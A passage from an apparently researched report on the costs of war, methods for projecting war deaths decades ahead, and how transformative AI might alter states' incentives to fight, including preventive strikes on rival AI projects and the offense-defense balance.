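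Weak economies might cause wars, rather than the other way round. Federle and colleagues find signs of this in civil wars, which tend to follow slow growth and rising prices, but not in wars between states. Their results hardly changed when they kept only wars between states and dropped six in which short-term economic trouble seemed to play a part.

Two earlier drafts gave much larger losses. Federle, Meier and colleagues estimated a fall of 30% in the February 2024 draft, and Federle and colleagues estimated 20% in the September 2024 draft.

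| Version | Wars included | How war enters the equation | Largest fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 96 cases of war between states, each with at least 10,000 casualties | Yes or no | 30% |
| September 2024 | 224 cases of war between states, with no minimum | Yes or no | 20% |
| March 2026 | 225 cases of war between states and 469 of civil or colonial war | Casualties as a share of population | Almost 10%, at 2% casualties |

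The estimate fell from 30% to 20% mainly because the team added smaller wars, though it also coded about three times as many battles. The fall from 20% to 10% has more to do with what counts as an average war. In the drafts, 20% and 30% are the average falls across the wars included. The final version estimates the fall for each casualty and reports the result for a war with 2% casualties. Wars between states average 3.5% casualties, and scaling "almost 10 percent" up to that level gives about 17%, not far from the September figure. Civil and colonial wars average only 0.74% casualties. Adding them made the average war less severe but barely changed the estimated damage from a war of given severity.

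Most wars are much milder than the average. The median war in the final data has casualties of 0.15% of the population. If costs were strictly proportional to casualties, it would cost less than 1% of output. That estimate is probably too low, judging by a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* for April 2026. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts since 1946, many of them with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year, and left out those too small or scattered to affect a whole economy. Compared with countries at peace in the same years, output in countries where fighting broke out fell by about 3% at the start and by about 7% within five years, and the losses were still visible after a decade. Even the minor conflicts brought a clear drop at the start.

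The 7% and 10% figures cover different sets of wars, so they don't conflict. Neither measures welfare. Output can rise in wartime because a government puts people to work making shells, even as living standards fall. In the major conflicts that Balima and colleagues examined, private consumption and investment fell while government consumption held steady, as money moved to the military.

Converting lost output and deaths into permanent consumption cuts allows a rough comparison. If output falls steadily to 10% below trend in year four and recovers steadily by year twelve, the country loses a total of 60% of one year's output. If consumption falls in proportion to output, the factor of 40 from the last section converts this loss to a permanent consumption cut of 1.5%. Federle and colleagues assume that civil wars wound three people for each one killed, so casualties of 2% of the population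 include deaths of 0.5%. Valued at seven times lifetime income, these deaths equal a permanent consumption cut of about 3.4%. The welfare loss from violent deaths is therefore more than twice the loss from lower output, even without counting indirect deaths.

### What people would pay for peace

That calculation covers a single war. *The Economic Welfare Cost of Conflict* (Blomberg and Hess, 2010) estimates the welfare lost from living with the risk of war, by asking what share of their consumption people would give up to be rid of war. The method comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who found in 1987 that Americans would give up less than a tenth of 1% of their consumption to be rid of booms and recessions.

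They began with consumption per person in 184 countries, mostly from 1950 to 2004, and estimated how it changes when each of eight kinds of conflict starts, continues and ends. The start of a small foreign war on home soil, for example, lowers that year's consumption growth by 4.8 percentage points. They then removed these effects from each country's history to obtain an imaginary peaceful path. In the notation of the last section, the two paths compare as follows:

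**τ = [(1 − Φ)/(1 − Φ\*)]^(1/(1 − γ)) − 1**

**Φ = (1 + g)^(1 − γ) × e^(γ(γ − 1)σ²/2) / (1 + ρ)**

Here g is the growth rate of consumption and σ is its volatility, measured as a standard deviation. Φ is the ratio of each year's discounted expected utility to the previous year's, and Φ\* is the same ratio on the peaceful path. The result, τ, is the permanent rise in consumption that would make life with war as good as life at peace.

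Blomberg and Hess set pure time preference, ρ, at 8% and γ at 2. In countries that had seen conflict, peace raises growth by 0.62 percentage points on average and lowers volatility from 6.15% to 5.79%. For a country that grows at 2% a year with war, those averages give a Φ of 0.911 and a Φ\* of 0.905. With γ at 2, τ is 0.0947/0.0888 − 1, or 6.6%, nearly all of it from faster growth.

Blomberg and Hess's own average across these countries is higher, at about 9%, partly because some countries lose far more than the rest. They estimate around 77% for Iraq and 59% for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, compared with 4.5% for the United States. Even countries that saw no conflict would gain 3.3%, because peace elsewhere would help the world economy grow. Raising consumption by 9% on the path with war is equivalent to giving up 8.3% of it on the peaceful path, so 8% to 9% is a fair summary.

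Blomberg and Hess call their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out deaths, grief and forced conscription. As a measure of lost consumption alone, though, it could be too high. They found no rebound in consumption after wars end, whereas Federle and colleagues found that output returns to trend. Civil wars also tend to break out when growth is already weak, so some of the slow growth attributed to war may have begun before the fighting.

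Other choices lower the estimate. Large foreign wars on home soil had no significant effect on consumption growth in their data, which they call somewhat surprising, so the final calculation gives these wars no direct effect on growth. Some hard-hit places, such as Angola, are also excluded because data are missing. The discount rate matters most. Lowering it from 8% to 4% raises the result in the worked example from 6.6% to 11.4%. The 9% figure therefore shows that war reduces welfare far more than ordinary recessions do, but it is neither a precise estimate nor a firm minimum.

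### Arming and fighting

Countries pay for armies even when they are at peace. Coe and Dalton (2023) argue in *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* that this neglected cost is larger than the cost of war, because most states arm in most years and few are at war. They take the cost of arming from military budgets. To estimate the cost of war, they start with case studies of the full cost of particular wars and use battle deaths to project the cost of others.

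Whether war or arming cost more in 2025 depends heavily on the number of indirect deaths. Military spending was $2,887 billion according to SIPRI, or $11.8 million for each of the 244,600 violent deaths. If only those deaths count, arming cost more unless a life is valued above $11.8 million, and the typical American value is $10 million. The break-even value falls to $3.9 million with two indirect deaths for each violent one, and to $2.4 million with four. If every life is valued at $10 million, in Sudan as in the United States, war cost more in both of these cases, even before counting lost output. At the lower values that economists infer for people on low incomes, arming may still have cost more. The comparison also makes war look somewhat more costly relative to arming than in most years, because 2025 was the second-deadliest year since 1994.

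Adding the two costs together would count some money twice, because military budgets pay for fighting wars as well as preparing for them. Some military spending also deters attacks, so a state that disarmed alone might save money but lose a war. The full $2,887 billion is a loss only relative to a baseline in which no state has reason to fear another.

The Institute for Economics and Peace publishes a still broader total for the economic cost of violence with its annual Global Peace Index. The total includes homicide, policing and private security as well as armies and wars, so anyone who quotes it as the cost of war is also counting a good deal of ordinary crime.

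### Harm outside the totals

These figures include little of what war does to survivors. Balima and colleagues compared people aged 50 and over in 41 countries and found that those who had lived through war did worse on tests of memory and reasoning and reported poorer physical abilities and mental health. The comparison excludes anyone who died before 50, so it may understate the damage.

The welfare loss from displacement is just as hard to estimate. A family that flees may find work abroad and add to another country's GDP, while losing its home, its neighbours and the use of its language. The death estimates also omit refugees who fled to countries at peace, because Jawad and colleagues could not attribute their deaths to war.

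Federle and colleagues also found that after a war starts, the press becomes less free, courts less independent and elections less fair in the country where the fighting takes place. Press freedom declines somewhat even in countries that send troops to fight elsewhere. People value these freedoms for their own sake, but the totals above don't include their loss.

Life-satisfaction surveys could in principle capture some of this, and the total might be large. If 50 million people living through wars each rated their lives one point lower for a year, the loss would be 50 million points. That is about the same as the loss from violent deaths in 2025, which comes to 49 million points if each death takes away 40 years of life at 5 points a year.

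## How can deaths from war be projected decades ahead?

If organised violence killed as many people every year as it did in 2025, it would kill 7.3 million over the next 30 years. The Second World War killed about ten times that number. A projection therefore has to account for wars that may never happen but would kill far more people than usual. Researchers can extrapolate from the statistics of past wars, model the conditions that make war likely, or ask experts and practised forecasters for probabilities.

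### Random starts and a heavy tail

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a pacifist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, worked out the standard statistical model in the 1940s. It has two parts. Wars between states begin at random, with the same chance every year, so a long peace makes the next war neither more nor less likely. Their sizes follow a power law:

**p(x) ∝ x^(−α), for x ≥ x₀**

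Here x is the number of battle deaths, x₀ is the size of the smallest war the law covers, and α sets how quickly wars become rarer as their size increases. When α is 1.53, the chance that a war exceeds a given size falls by only 31% each time that size doubles. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large wars account for much of the average.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested Richardson's model on 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with α = 1.53 ± 0.07. Statistical tests could not distinguish the historical record from random draws from the model.

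On this model, Clauset estimates a 43% chance of at least one war in 100 years with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million) or more. That works out at about 16% in 30 years. The single best-fitting curve gives 37% in 100 years. Clauset's figure is probably higher because it averages over many refitted curves, some with fatter tails.

### The largest possible war

When α is below 2, the average of a power law is infinite, because giant wars keep raising it without limit. But no war can kill more people than there are, so a projection needs a largest possible size, H. To find the average, multiply each size by its probability density, integrate from x₀ to H, and divide by the integral of the density over the same range:

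**Average = (α − 1)/(2 − α) × [H^(2−α) − x₀^(2−α)] / [x₀^(1−α) − H^(1−α)]**

With Clauset's values and H at 100 million, the average is 1.13 × 5,690 / 0.00906, or about 0.71 million battle deaths per war. The table gives the average for other caps. The last column shows expected battle deaths per year, which is the average multiplied by 0.28, the number of wars above the minimum size that begin each year.

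| Largest possible war, in battle deaths | Average war | Expected battle deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 0.30 million | 85,000 |
| 100 million | 0.71 million | 200,000 |
| 1 billion | 2.1 million | 590,000 |
| 8 billion | 5.6 million | 1.6 million |

Raising the cap on battle deaths in a single war from 100 million to 8 billion increases the average eightfold. With the higher cap, 87% of the average comes from wars with more than 100 million battle deaths, which would make up about one war in 175. No war that large has ever happened, so the historical record can't show which cap is right.

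The other inputs have smaller effects. With the cap at 8 billion, raising α from 1.46 to 1.60, the two ends of its margin of error, lowers the average from 11.2 million to 2.8 million. Battle deaths also exclude most civilian deaths. The Second World War killed about 4.4 people for each battle death. At that ratio, a war with 1.8 billion battle deaths would kill everyone alive, so 8 billion is too high a cap on battle deaths. A cap of 1.8 billion gives an average of 2.8 million battle deaths, or about 12 million deaths of all kinds.

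A simulation gives some reason to think the power law is more than a coincidental fit. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues, 2019) starts from the finding that the death tolls of attacks and battles within a single war also follow a power law, with an exponent near 2.5. The paper simulates 1,000 wars as collections of such events, with a different number of events in each, and adds up the deaths. The totals followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.5 to 1.7, the range that researchers find for real wars. The largest simulated wars had both an unusually high share of large events and a great many events overall. However, the simulation has no limit on population or supplies, so it can't show how deadly a war could get.

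### The shadow mean

A heavy tail also makes the average death toll of past wars misleading. Suppose that one war in 1,000 kills a billion people. Such wars add a million deaths to the true average, but about nine in ten records of 100 wars would include none of them.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to correct for the missing giants. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and scaled the casualties up to today's world population. Then they transformed each size Y:

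**Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]**

L is the smallest conflict in the calculation, at 145,000 casualties, and H is the world population, then 7.2 billion. The transformation hardly changes casualty figures far below H but raises those near H towards infinity. For example, 73 million casualties become 73.4 million, while 7.1 billion become about 31 billion. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the transformed figures, which have no upper limit, and then converted the curve back to real casualties. The average of the converted curve is the shadow mean.

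For conflicts above 145,000 casualties, the shadow mean is 36.9 million and the plain average of the record is 17.7 million. At other thresholds, the shadow mean is between 1.9 and 2.9 times the plain average. Raising the cap H to 9 billion increases the 36.9 million estimate only to 40.4 million, which Cirillo and Taleb take as a sign that the exact cap hardly matters. But they varied H only between 6 and 9 billion, so they didn't test whether a war could kill billions of people at all.

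The scaling also gives ancient wars enormous weight. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, which becomes about 390 million at today's population, more than the scaled figure for the Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb say the true toll could be ten times smaller. The tail stayed heavy when they removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts at random, so that finding looks reliable. The figure of 36.9 million is much less reliable, and it applies only to conflicts that are already very large.

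### Has war declined?

Richardson's model assumes that nothing has changed since the 1820s, but the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has been falling for centuries. Great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Nuclear weapons make such a war potentially suicidal, trade makes it expensive, and democracies very rarely fight one another. But trade was also booming just before the First World War, and peace among democracies doesn't extend to China or Russia, since neither is a democracy.

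Clauset looked for a decline in large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. To see how unusual this was, Clauset kept the starting year of every war, redrew its size at random from the whole record, and repeated this many times. In 62% of these simulated histories, at least one stretch was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If large wars continue at their post-war pace, the decline will not become statistically significant for about another 100 years.

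That test looks for a calm stretch anywhere in the record. A narrower test is more relevant for someone who expected a change in the 1940s because nuclear weapons arrived then. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be about 10%. This is mild evidence of a decline, but the test makes it look slightly stronger than it is, because people noticed the long peace before they chose the date.

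The dispute is partly about what to count. Pinker emphasises deaths as a share of population, which have fallen more than absolute numbers. Clauset objects that dividing by world population treats population growth in Canada as if it made a war in Yemen less deadly. The share measures each person's risk, but the total welfare loss depends on how many people die.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller replied to Pinker by measuring how often pairs of states that could plausibly fight exchanged fire. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1816 apart from the world wars, and the rate did not fall until around 2000. Braumoeller also found no sign that wars had become less deadly once they began.

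The Correlates of War data used in both replies may hide a real decline in war. The project recognises only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them in Europe, which was then entering an unusually peaceful few decades. Comparing early nineteenth-century Europe with the whole world today makes the past look calmer than it was. The record fits a halving in the rate of large wars at least as well as it fits no change. Such a halving would also halve the expected deaths, but the cap has a much larger effect.

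### Could a war kill everyone?

Under Clauset's best-fitting curve, with no cap on deaths, a war above the minimum size has a 0.06% chance of reaching 8 billion battle deaths. The chance of at least one war that large over 30 years is about 0.5%, a surprisingly high chance of human extinction.

Critics of this extrapolation point out that other heavy-tailed curves fit the same wars about as well but give lower probabilities for larger ones. If α rises from 1.53 to 3 for wars larger than the Second World War, the yearly chance of an extinction-level war drops from about 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 50 million, and the average battle deaths per war drop from 5.6 million to 0.8 million. No recorded war is that large, so the data can't show which curve is right. There are also practical limits, since a war that had killed nine in ten people would have few soldiers left to kill the rest, including people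 on remote farms and islands. An uncapped power law also gives some probability to a war with 80 billion deaths, about ten times the world's population, so it must fail at some size.

Defenders of the extrapolation reply that nuclear weapons and engineered diseases could kill far more people than any nineteenth-century army could. They also distrust the tiny probabilities that thinner-tailed curves produce, because nobody can be nearly certain which curve is right. This second point seems sound. If the power law has even a one in ten chance of holding for the largest wars, it contributes a probability of 0.05% over 30 years, far more than the alternatives do. But the one in ten is a judgement about weapons and human survival that cannot be derived by fitting curves to past wars.

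### Projecting civil conflict from its causes

Civil wars are more common than wars between states, and they tend to break out in poor countries with a recent history of fighting. Researchers can therefore project them from forecasts of income, education and population. They use past data to estimate how these conditions affect each country's yearly risk of civil war, then simulate each future year in turn. A simulated war raises the risk of fighting in the same country and its neighbours the following year.

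In *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (2013), the political scientist Håvard Hegre and colleagues forecast that the share of countries with internal conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050. They had first tested their model by estimating it on data up to 2000 and comparing its predictions with what happened from 2007 to 2009. It correctly predicted 79% of the conflicts, with false alarms in 8.5% of peaceful cases.

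Cederman and Pengl show that the number of internal conflicts instead rose sharply in the early 2010s, reaching a record in 2015 and 2016. By 2025 the Uppsala programme's count of all conflicts involving a government had reached 65. These are counts of conflicts rather than shares of countries in conflict, and 2050 is still far off, but the early years do not support the forecast of a decline. The model's good test results are also weaker evidence for the forecast than they seem. Because conflicts tend to persist, a model can do well at identifying the countries that will be at war in a few years and still miss a change in the worldwide trend.

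Later work replaced the single forecast with scenarios. Climate researchers use five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, or SSPs, which are standard storylines for population, education and income up to 2100:

- SSP1 describes sustainable development.
- SSP2 continues past trends.
- SSP3 has rival regions and slow growth.
- SSP4 has deep inequality.
- SSP5 has rapid growth on fossil fuels.

*Forecasting civil conflict along the shared socioeconomic pathways* (Hegre, Buhaug and colleagues, 2016) estimated conflict risks from 1960 to 2013 and simulated each pathway to 2100. Conflict fell most in the pathways with heavy investment in broad social development, and SSP1 was as peaceful as SSP5. In the simulations, schooling and poverty relief in poor countries reduced conflict far more than further growth in rich ones. Under transformative technology, who receives the extra income may therefore affect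 conflict more than how fast world income grows.

These simulations took economic growth as given, although war reduces growth. Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues simulated the two together in *The ‘conflict trap’ reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways* (2023), so that a war made a country poorer and poverty made another war more likely. Conflict remained common in SSP3 and SSP4. Across countries, income at the end of the century was on average 25% lower than in the standard projections. Petrova and Hegre (2024) give losses of 50% to 70% for Afghanistan, Niger, Yemen and the Philippines. They also note that one widely used growth model projects that the Democratic Republic of the Congo will be as rich as France by 2100. A conflict forecast that relies on such growth will probably predict too little conflict.

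*Projecting armed conflict risk in Africa towards 2050 along the SSP-RCP scenarios* (Hoch et al., 2021) trained a machine-learning model on conflicts from 1995 to 2015 in areas smaller than countries. Projected risk in 2050 is low in most regions under SSP1, except in the Horn of Africa and parts of East Africa. It rises under SSP3, especially in Central Africa and much of West Africa. Adding rainfall, floods and soil moisture barely changed the model's accuracy. The model found only about 62% of the conflicts in the test data. It also omits political instability and the exclusion of ethnic groups from power, both of which affect the risk of war, because nobody has projected them along the pathways.

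All these studies project where and how often conflict occurs, but not how many people it kills, and they leave out wars between states. In 2025, the war between Russia and Ukraine killed more people than the other 64 conflicts involving a government combined. Those 64 conflicts caused at most 58,900 deaths, so halving their death toll would have saved fewer than 30,000 lives.

### Asking forecasters

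Researchers ask people to judge the chance of nuclear war because it can't be estimated from a record of past nuclear wars. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest such survey of specialists. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. They typically spent nine hours on two surveys.

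| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Experts who gave high estimates cited tension between nuclear powers, new weapons technology and the decay of arms control. Those who gave low estimates cited nearly eighty years without nuclear use, and some doubted that a war would kill 10 million people unless the attackers targeted cities. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. For someone who held all three median views, half of the total risk would come from scenarios with an invasion.

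The survey also indicates how much of the loss could be avoided. The median expert thought that six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. A secure crisis network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states ranked as the most effective, though experts gave it only a 15% chance of adoption. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), respondents attached less importance to widely discussed measures such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

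The median is a cautious summary of answers this spread out, because the expected loss depends on the average probability. The experts' average must be above 6%, since a quarter of them answered 18.5% or more. The answers are also inconsistent between surveys. In a 2022 tournament that Williams and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. Superforecasters later gave only a 1% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045. Different people took part, and the periods differ by a few years, but this can hardly explain why they gave a higher probability to an event with 80 times as many deaths. Such estimates could easily be several times too high or too low.

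Forecasters can also use judgement to decide how much weight to give the rival views of the long peace. Great powers have fought one another about twice a century, which implies a chance of about 2% each year. Suppose the alternative view is that this chance has undergone a lasting fall to 0.4%, a figure chosen for illustration. The chance of no such war in the 73 years since the Korean War was 23% at the old rate and 75% at the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the old rate a weight of 23%, which implies a 19% chance of a great-power war in the next 30 years. That chance would be 30% for someone who started with 80% confidence in the old rate, and 14% for someone who started with 20%. Even a firm believer in the long peace should therefore take the risk seriously, unless the new rate is much lower than 0.4%.

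### The next 30 years

The table puts the three approaches on a similar timescale. The first row repeats the 2025 toll for comparison, and the row for the 2024 survey extends its yearly risk from 2045 to 30 years.

| Method | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 repeated | All organised violence | 7.3 million violent deaths |
| Power law, cap of 100 million | Battle deaths in wars between states | 6 million expected |
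| Power law, cap of 8 billion | Battle deaths in wars between states | 47 million expected |
| Modelling causes | Mainly civil conflict | At most 0.9 million fewer deaths if the toll halves at once |
| 2024 nuclear survey | Nuclear war with over 10 million deaths | 1.4% (superforecasters) to 7% (experts) |
| 2022 tournament | Nuclear deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 1.8% (superforecasters) to 3.4% (experts) |

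The 2022 answers imply at least 15 to 27 million expected deaths, since each percentage point of risk adds at least 8 million. Over the same period, Clauset's best-fitting curve gives a 1.7% chance of a war with 800 million battle deaths, and a 3.6% chance of a war that kills 800 million people in all, if the Second World War's ratio of total to battle deaths holds. These figures are close to the forecasters' 1.8% and 3.4%, but the match is partly luck, because the forecasters were judging only nuclear deaths. Some of them may also have had the statistics of past wars in mind. Still, people who thought hard about nuclear war did not treat 100 million deaths as an upper limit, so a projection that stops there probably leaves out much of the expected loss.

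An estimate can use the pathways for civil conflict and the power law for wars between states, with several caps. It shouldn't also add the nuclear forecasts, because the power law's largest wars would very likely be nuclear. The expected total will also differ greatly from the total in the most likely future. Clauset's figures give an 84% chance that the next 30 years pass without a war on the scale of the Second World War.

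## Would transformative technology make war more or less likely?

If states keep going to war as they have since 1823, Clauset's figures give a 16% chance of another war on the scale of the Second World War in the next 30 years. Transformative technology could change that chance by changing states' reasons for fighting. Most formal research on those reasons starts from the bargaining model in Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995).

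### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

Fighting destroys lives and property that the two sides could have kept. Suppose that states A and B dispute territory worth 100, that A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and that each side would suffer losses of 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 therefore leaves both better off than war.

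Rational leaders can still miss such a deal because each state knows things about its own forces that its rival doesn't, and each can gain by bluffing. If A puts its chance of victory at 80% and B puts its own at 60%, A will demand at least 70 and B at least 50, and no division of 100 satisfies both.

States can also fail to reach a deal because nobody can enforce promises between them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how this leads to war when power is shifting. A state that expects to grow stronger would like to promise its rival generous terms forever, but the rival knows that the state will want to break the promise once it is strong. If the shift is large and fast enough, the rival fights while it still has the advantage.

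A simple version of the argument shows when that happens. Let V be the value of everything in dispute over all future years, and f the share of it that arrives before the balance of power shifts. The declining state's chance of victory is p₁ now and p₂ after the shift, and war costs it c. If it waits, its rival can hand over at most fV before the shift. Assume that the two then divide what remains in line with their new chances of victory. The declining state does better to attack now if

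**p₁V − c > fV + (1 − f)p₂V**

Suppose V is 100, the declining state's chance of victory is about to fall from 60% to 20%, and only a tenth of the value arrives before then. Attacking now is worth 60 − c. Waiting is worth at most 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, so the state attacks if war costs it less than 32. The table shows variations on this example.

| Expected change in the chance of victory | Share of value arriving first | Most that waiting is worth | Attacks if war costs less than |
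|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 20% | 10% | 28 | 32 |
| 60% to 50% | 10% | 55 | 5 |
| 60% to 20% | 50% | 60 | 0, so never |
| Even odds of a fall to 20% or no change | 10% | 46 | 14 |

A slow shift is much safer than a fast one, because the rising state has time to buy its rival off.

### Would a state attack a rival's AI project?

Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could produce an exceptionally large and fast shift in power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the only state with it could speed up all its military research and perhaps dominate every other state. They expect rivals to act before that happens, noting that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The possible actions they list range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks,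 missile strikes on data centres and wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat could keep the peace. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Because data centres are easy to sabotage, a government should expect its bid for dominance to fail, and so shouldn't make one. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they recommend that states agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

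Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see the same incentives as a reason not to race. If states know that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a state that races for it invites attack. A rival might still hold back, they say, if it did not grasp what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed it could win the race itself. They regard secrecy as unlikely, given the size of such a project. They also accept that a nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race, so they expect a limited cyber or conventional strike that the attacker hopes will not escalate.

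In the first row of the table, a strike that was sure to preserve the old balance would be worth 32 to the declining state, because it would keep 60 rather than 28. If the state would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of everything in dispute, the strike is worthwhile only when the chance of it causing such a war is below 3.2%. If the strike has only an even chance of stopping the project, the limit falls to 1.6%. A government would have to be very confident that it could control the escalation for a strike to be worthwhile.

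Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues still think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again to prevent a decisive shift in power. An AI race could also make war more likely over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

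In the bargaining model, a declining state is less likely to attack if it doubts that the shift will happen. If it would lose 20 from fighting, it attacks only if it thinks the shift has more than a two-thirds chance of happening. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use similar reasoning to suggest how the United States could avoid a preventive attack. Before attacking, a rival would have to believe that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival is 90% sure of each, given the ones before, it puts the overall chance at 73%, which is above two-thirds, so it attacks. If it is only 80% sure of the last, the overall chance falls to 65%, and it waits.

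Patell and Guest consider two ways a government could reassure its rivals. It could make aggression damaging to itself, for example by staking its reputation on a public promise of restraint. Or it could make its own aggression very difficult or impossible, which would be more convincing but may need technology that doesn't exist yet. Public promises are weak because a dominant state may no longer care about its reputation, and a new president may want different things. Patell and Guest conclude that America would find it hard to make its restraint credible if it were certain to gain overwhelming power, and easier if its rivals were unsure that it would. Reassurance would therefore probably work best before the shift in power looks inevitable.

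### Does more investment favour attack or defence?

Even without superintelligence, AI could make weapons and software much cheaper to produce in quantity. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model ground invasions and cyberattacks in which attacker and defender both invest more. In these models, the extra investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

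In the cyberattack model, a defender's software contains N flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are each measured by the number of flaws that side can expect to find. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed:

**Expected usable flaws = min(N, A) × [N − min(N, D)]/N**

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort to find them. If each finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 10 × 0.9 = 9 usable flaws. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100.

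Invasions follow the same pattern because a border has a limited number of places to defend. Suppose there are ten possible points of attack, at most one unit of force fits at each, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each side has one unit, the defender can put only a tenth of a unit at each point, and 0.8 attacking units get through. If each side has two units, 1.2 get through, and if each has five, none do.

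The pattern has exceptions. When one side fires missiles at a ship and the other tries to shoot them down, some always get through, and doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that large swarms of defensive drones might eventually fill the airspace around a target, but they are far from certain.

Later work on cyberattacks complicates the hopeful long-run result. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this result depends on defenders making the investment. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a defender whose spending on AI raises the return on the attacker's spending, so the defender's early advantage can shrink as it spends more. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to which side would gain.

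An advantage for attackers also has an uncertain effect on welfare. The traditional view is that it makes war more likely, since each side gains more by striking and has more to fear from waiting. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, accept this but argue that the resulting wars would be shorter and less harmful. In their model, welfare is highest when defence is very strong. It is lowest between the two extremes, where states arm heavily and fight long wars, and somewhat higher when attack is very strong.

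In the accounting formula, an advantage for attackers would raise h, the chance of war, but might lower m, its average size. The possible drop in m is weak reassurance, since Bressler and colleagues warn that leaders often overestimate the power of attack, as in 1914, when Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia expecting a quick victory. The model also measures welfare by states' payoffs, so it doesn't show how many civilians would die in a short war with much deadlier weapons.

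### Could AI find hidden nuclear forces?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, which is why several countries hide missiles in submarines or on trucks. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could make the ocean "transparent", exposing submarines, locate mobile launchers, or guide a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. A country that could no longer retaliate might be open to blackmail. It might also fire early in a crisis rather than risk losing its weapons.

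A disarming attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the target has 200 warheads, each with the same independent chance of surviving and getting through. An attacker that stopped 99% of them would still be hit by two on average. To have a 90% chance of being hit by none, it would have to stop 99.95%. The assumption of independence may be too comforting, since a single breakthrough in sensors could expose every submarine at once. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's more recent view that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones devised by a superintelligence. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

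### Cheaper wars, richer states and better information

Machines could also reduce the losses from war by replacing soldiers. In the opening example, each side loses 10 by fighting, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances can add up to as much as 120% before a deal becomes impossible. If machines reduce each side's loss to 2, the limit is 104%. Smaller losses therefore leave much less room for overconfidence. They also make preventive war more attractive, because a declining state is more likely to accept them. The change would be smaller in a war that still destroyed cities, since machines can replace soldiers but not the civilians who live there.

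Economic growth might have the opposite effect, because rich countries have more to lose, but in the model this depends on whgrowth raises the losses from war more than the value of what is in dispute. If both become 20 times larger, the likelihood of war stays the same. Growth makes war less likely if it mainly increases what war would destroy, such as cities and trade, and more likely if it mainly increases the prize, such as control of the best chip factories. People who are 20 times richer would also give up far more goods to avoid a death, which should make their governments more cautious, at least where leaders answer to voters.

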